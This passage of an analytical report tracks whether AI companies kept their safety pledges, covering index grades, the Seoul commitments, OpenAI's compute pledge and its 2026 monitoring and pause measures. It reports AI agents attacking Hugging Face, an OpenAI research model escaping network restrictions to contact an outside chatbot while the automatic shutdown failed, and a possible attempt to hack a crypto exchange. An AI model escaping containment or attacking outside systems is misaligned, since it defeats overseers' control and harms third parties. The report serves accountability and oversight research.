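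Some of the high scores are also too generous. The average for labeling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Readers also can't tell from the scores whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the pledge.

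Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on each promise about six months after making it. The Accord's signatories haven't agreed to do this, but a legislator could ask them to. For the Accord's promises, the six months end on March 29, 2027.

### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, published a more recent comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

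The table compares the results with those in the previous summer's *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
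| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

The institute added and changed indicators between the two editions, so small differences in score mean little, but xAI's score fell by almost half. The more important finding for a record of promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

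Mistral complained that the index penalizes open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers decide which safety controls to add. That is a fair point about controls in use, but a poor reason not to publish a safety framework. The decision to release an open model matters even more because the developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

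There are other reasons to treat the grades with caution. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organized, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the index's publisher. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in July, the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the grades, since readers can compare the old and new frameworks themselves.

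### The Seoul promise not to build

The strongest of these pledges dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

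This promise covered development as well as release and had no exception for what rivals did. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The text also allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why, so a company could keep its promise by raising its threshold.

What followed varied by company:

- **xAI** published a draft on time, but by Gallagher's account it consisted largely of placeholders. The full version came six months late. It barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time in a standard honesty test, and a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own can do more harm by lying than one that only chats. Unless the framework already contained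 that exception, the entry is "dropped".
- **Google** promised new tests whenever an update made a model materially more capable. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its earlier tests still applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. Without the test dates, it is impossible to tell whether Google kept its promise.
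- **OpenAI** gave itself room in 2025 to release a dangerous model if a rival had already released a similar one.
- **Anthropic** replaced its main promise to pause in February 2026.

OpenAI's exception is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The best argument for it is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once a similar one is on sale. But the same argument would justify releasing a third and a fourth, and one of the four companies that weakened their pledges has to be the first to release such a model. This record therefore lists the Seoul promise as "changed" for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

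### Testing the companies' reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". This pressure is real, but the companies could have predicted it when they made their promises. In July 2024, researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht warned that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient."

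If rivals are the only thing preventing a company from keeping a promise, the company can specify what those rivals would have to do for it to restore the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all supported a joint pause in principle, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of their proposals defined what would start the pause, what would end it or who would judge. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that they can stop some work alone. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models in November. These pauses were partial, so they don't prove that a company could survive a long and complete one.

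Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason, which was that strict rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Someone who knows that finding such a capability will stop the whole company has a strong motive not to find it. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic's staff gave in to this pressure, though outsiders can't check. But his argument is at least as good a reason not to let a company judge whether it has crossed its own thresholds as it is to avoid strict thresholds. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let someone outside the company make that judgment.

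Companies also say they revised their promises because they learned more about the risks. If that were the whole explanation, some revisions would be stricter and others looser. Many have been stricter. For example, Google added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, and OpenAI's August 2026 measures went beyond what its framework required. But all four companies loosened the promise to stop, and commercial pressure explains that better than new knowledge does.

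Laws can also give companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic only against the framework would probably pass the company. The ledger should therefore record which document each promise comes from.

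### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024, both team leaders resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20%.

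That July, five senators wrote to Sam Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor the promise, stop enforcing agreements that banned former staff from criticizing it, and let the government test its next major model before release. OpenAI answered within about ten days. Altman wrote publicly that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

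| Promise | Deadline | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, for controlling superintelligence | July 2027 | Leike's and Fortune's accounts; the end of the team | Changed |
| At least 20% of computing resources, for safety across the company (2024) | None | No breakdown in Altman's statement | Impossible to tell |
| Early government access to the next major model (2024) | Before release | An agreement that August; American and British institutes tested o1 before its full release | Kept |
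| No enforcement of most non-disparagement terms (2024) | Immediate | OpenAI's notices to former staff | Kept, as far as outsiders know |

The two versions of the 20% promise sound alike, but a company could keep either one while breaking the other. Suppose it had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and has 2 million in 2027. Under the first version, it must set aside 20,000 chips, which is 1% of its 2027 total. Under the second, read literally, it must set aside 400,000. But the second version covers "safety efforts" of any kind, so the company might count the chips that run its spam filters.

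The 20% that OpenAI estimated in August 2026 was the cost of monitoring some models, not a share of all its computing power. Altman said that month that OpenAI was moving many researchers and a lot of computing power to safety work, but he gave no total. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how much computing power it used in a year, how much of it went to safety, and what it counted as safety. An auditor could check these figures against the company's usage records.

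### OpenAI's August 2026 measures

OpenAI's promises from August 2026 are easier to track because they are more specific, and because an accident soon tested them.

On August 7, OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model 27 days later. Since OpenAI alone decided which safeguards were right, outsiders can't tell whether it waited long enough.

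The two-week pause that OpenAI disclosed on August 18 applied to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The large run that OpenAI kept on hold was also reinforcement learning. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity being detected. It also promised to pause a run if staff couldn't rule out danger within 30 minutes of a severe alert, and to build an automated shutdown.

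On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

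| Promise | What happened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the largest planned training run | OpenAI resumed advanced training on October 23, without settling whether this run had begun | Impossible to tell |
| Monitor more training and testing | The monitors caught the September escape | Kept in this case, by OpenAI's account |
| Alert staff within 30 minutes | The alert took at most 15 | Kept in this case |
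| Pause within 30 minutes if staff can't rule out danger | The run went on for two and a half hours | Late |
| Build an automated shutdown | It failed on September 20 | Impossible to tell whether it works now |

The monitoring had improved. In July, OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked another company, while in September it detected an incident within minutes. The response in September was much worse than the detection. The 30-minute pause rule applies only to alerts with the highest priority. If the September alert had that priority, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. If it didn't, the rule failed to cover a model that had escaped its test environment, which would be a more serious fault.

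Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August security measures had been insufficient. The escape Kahn described was the first that OpenAI had disclosed since those measures, but it may not have been the only one. The research firm Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.

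OpenAI responded by again pausing the training of its most capable models, and said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. On October 23 it resumed training and internal use of those models, after tightening security and cutting off internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions for restarting. Six days after the restart, House Democrats asked it to keep its pause in place. They may have missed the restart or meant a different pause. A ledger of promises would have helped them make clear which pause they meant and whether they knew it had ended.

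Some online commenters had already asked in August how outsiders could verify that OpenAI had made its systems safer. A few suspected that a safety pause might be a cover for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't rule that out for the August pause. It is a poor explanation for the September one, because OpenAI also disclosed that its own shutdown had failed, which didn't help its image.

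OpenAI set itself a new standard between the second pause and the restart. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." It described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. Twenty-five days later, it restarted that kind of training. A reporter could ask whether OpenAI wrote the documentation before restarting, and who outside the company has read it.

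A company can also replace old promises in a newer document without announcing the change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, describes the company's safeguards from research to release and how it responds to incidents. Anyone tracking the August promises should compare it line by line with the August post. If a promise such as the 30-minute rule is missing from a newer post, OpenAI may only have shortened the text, so they should ask whether the rule still applies before marking it "dropped".
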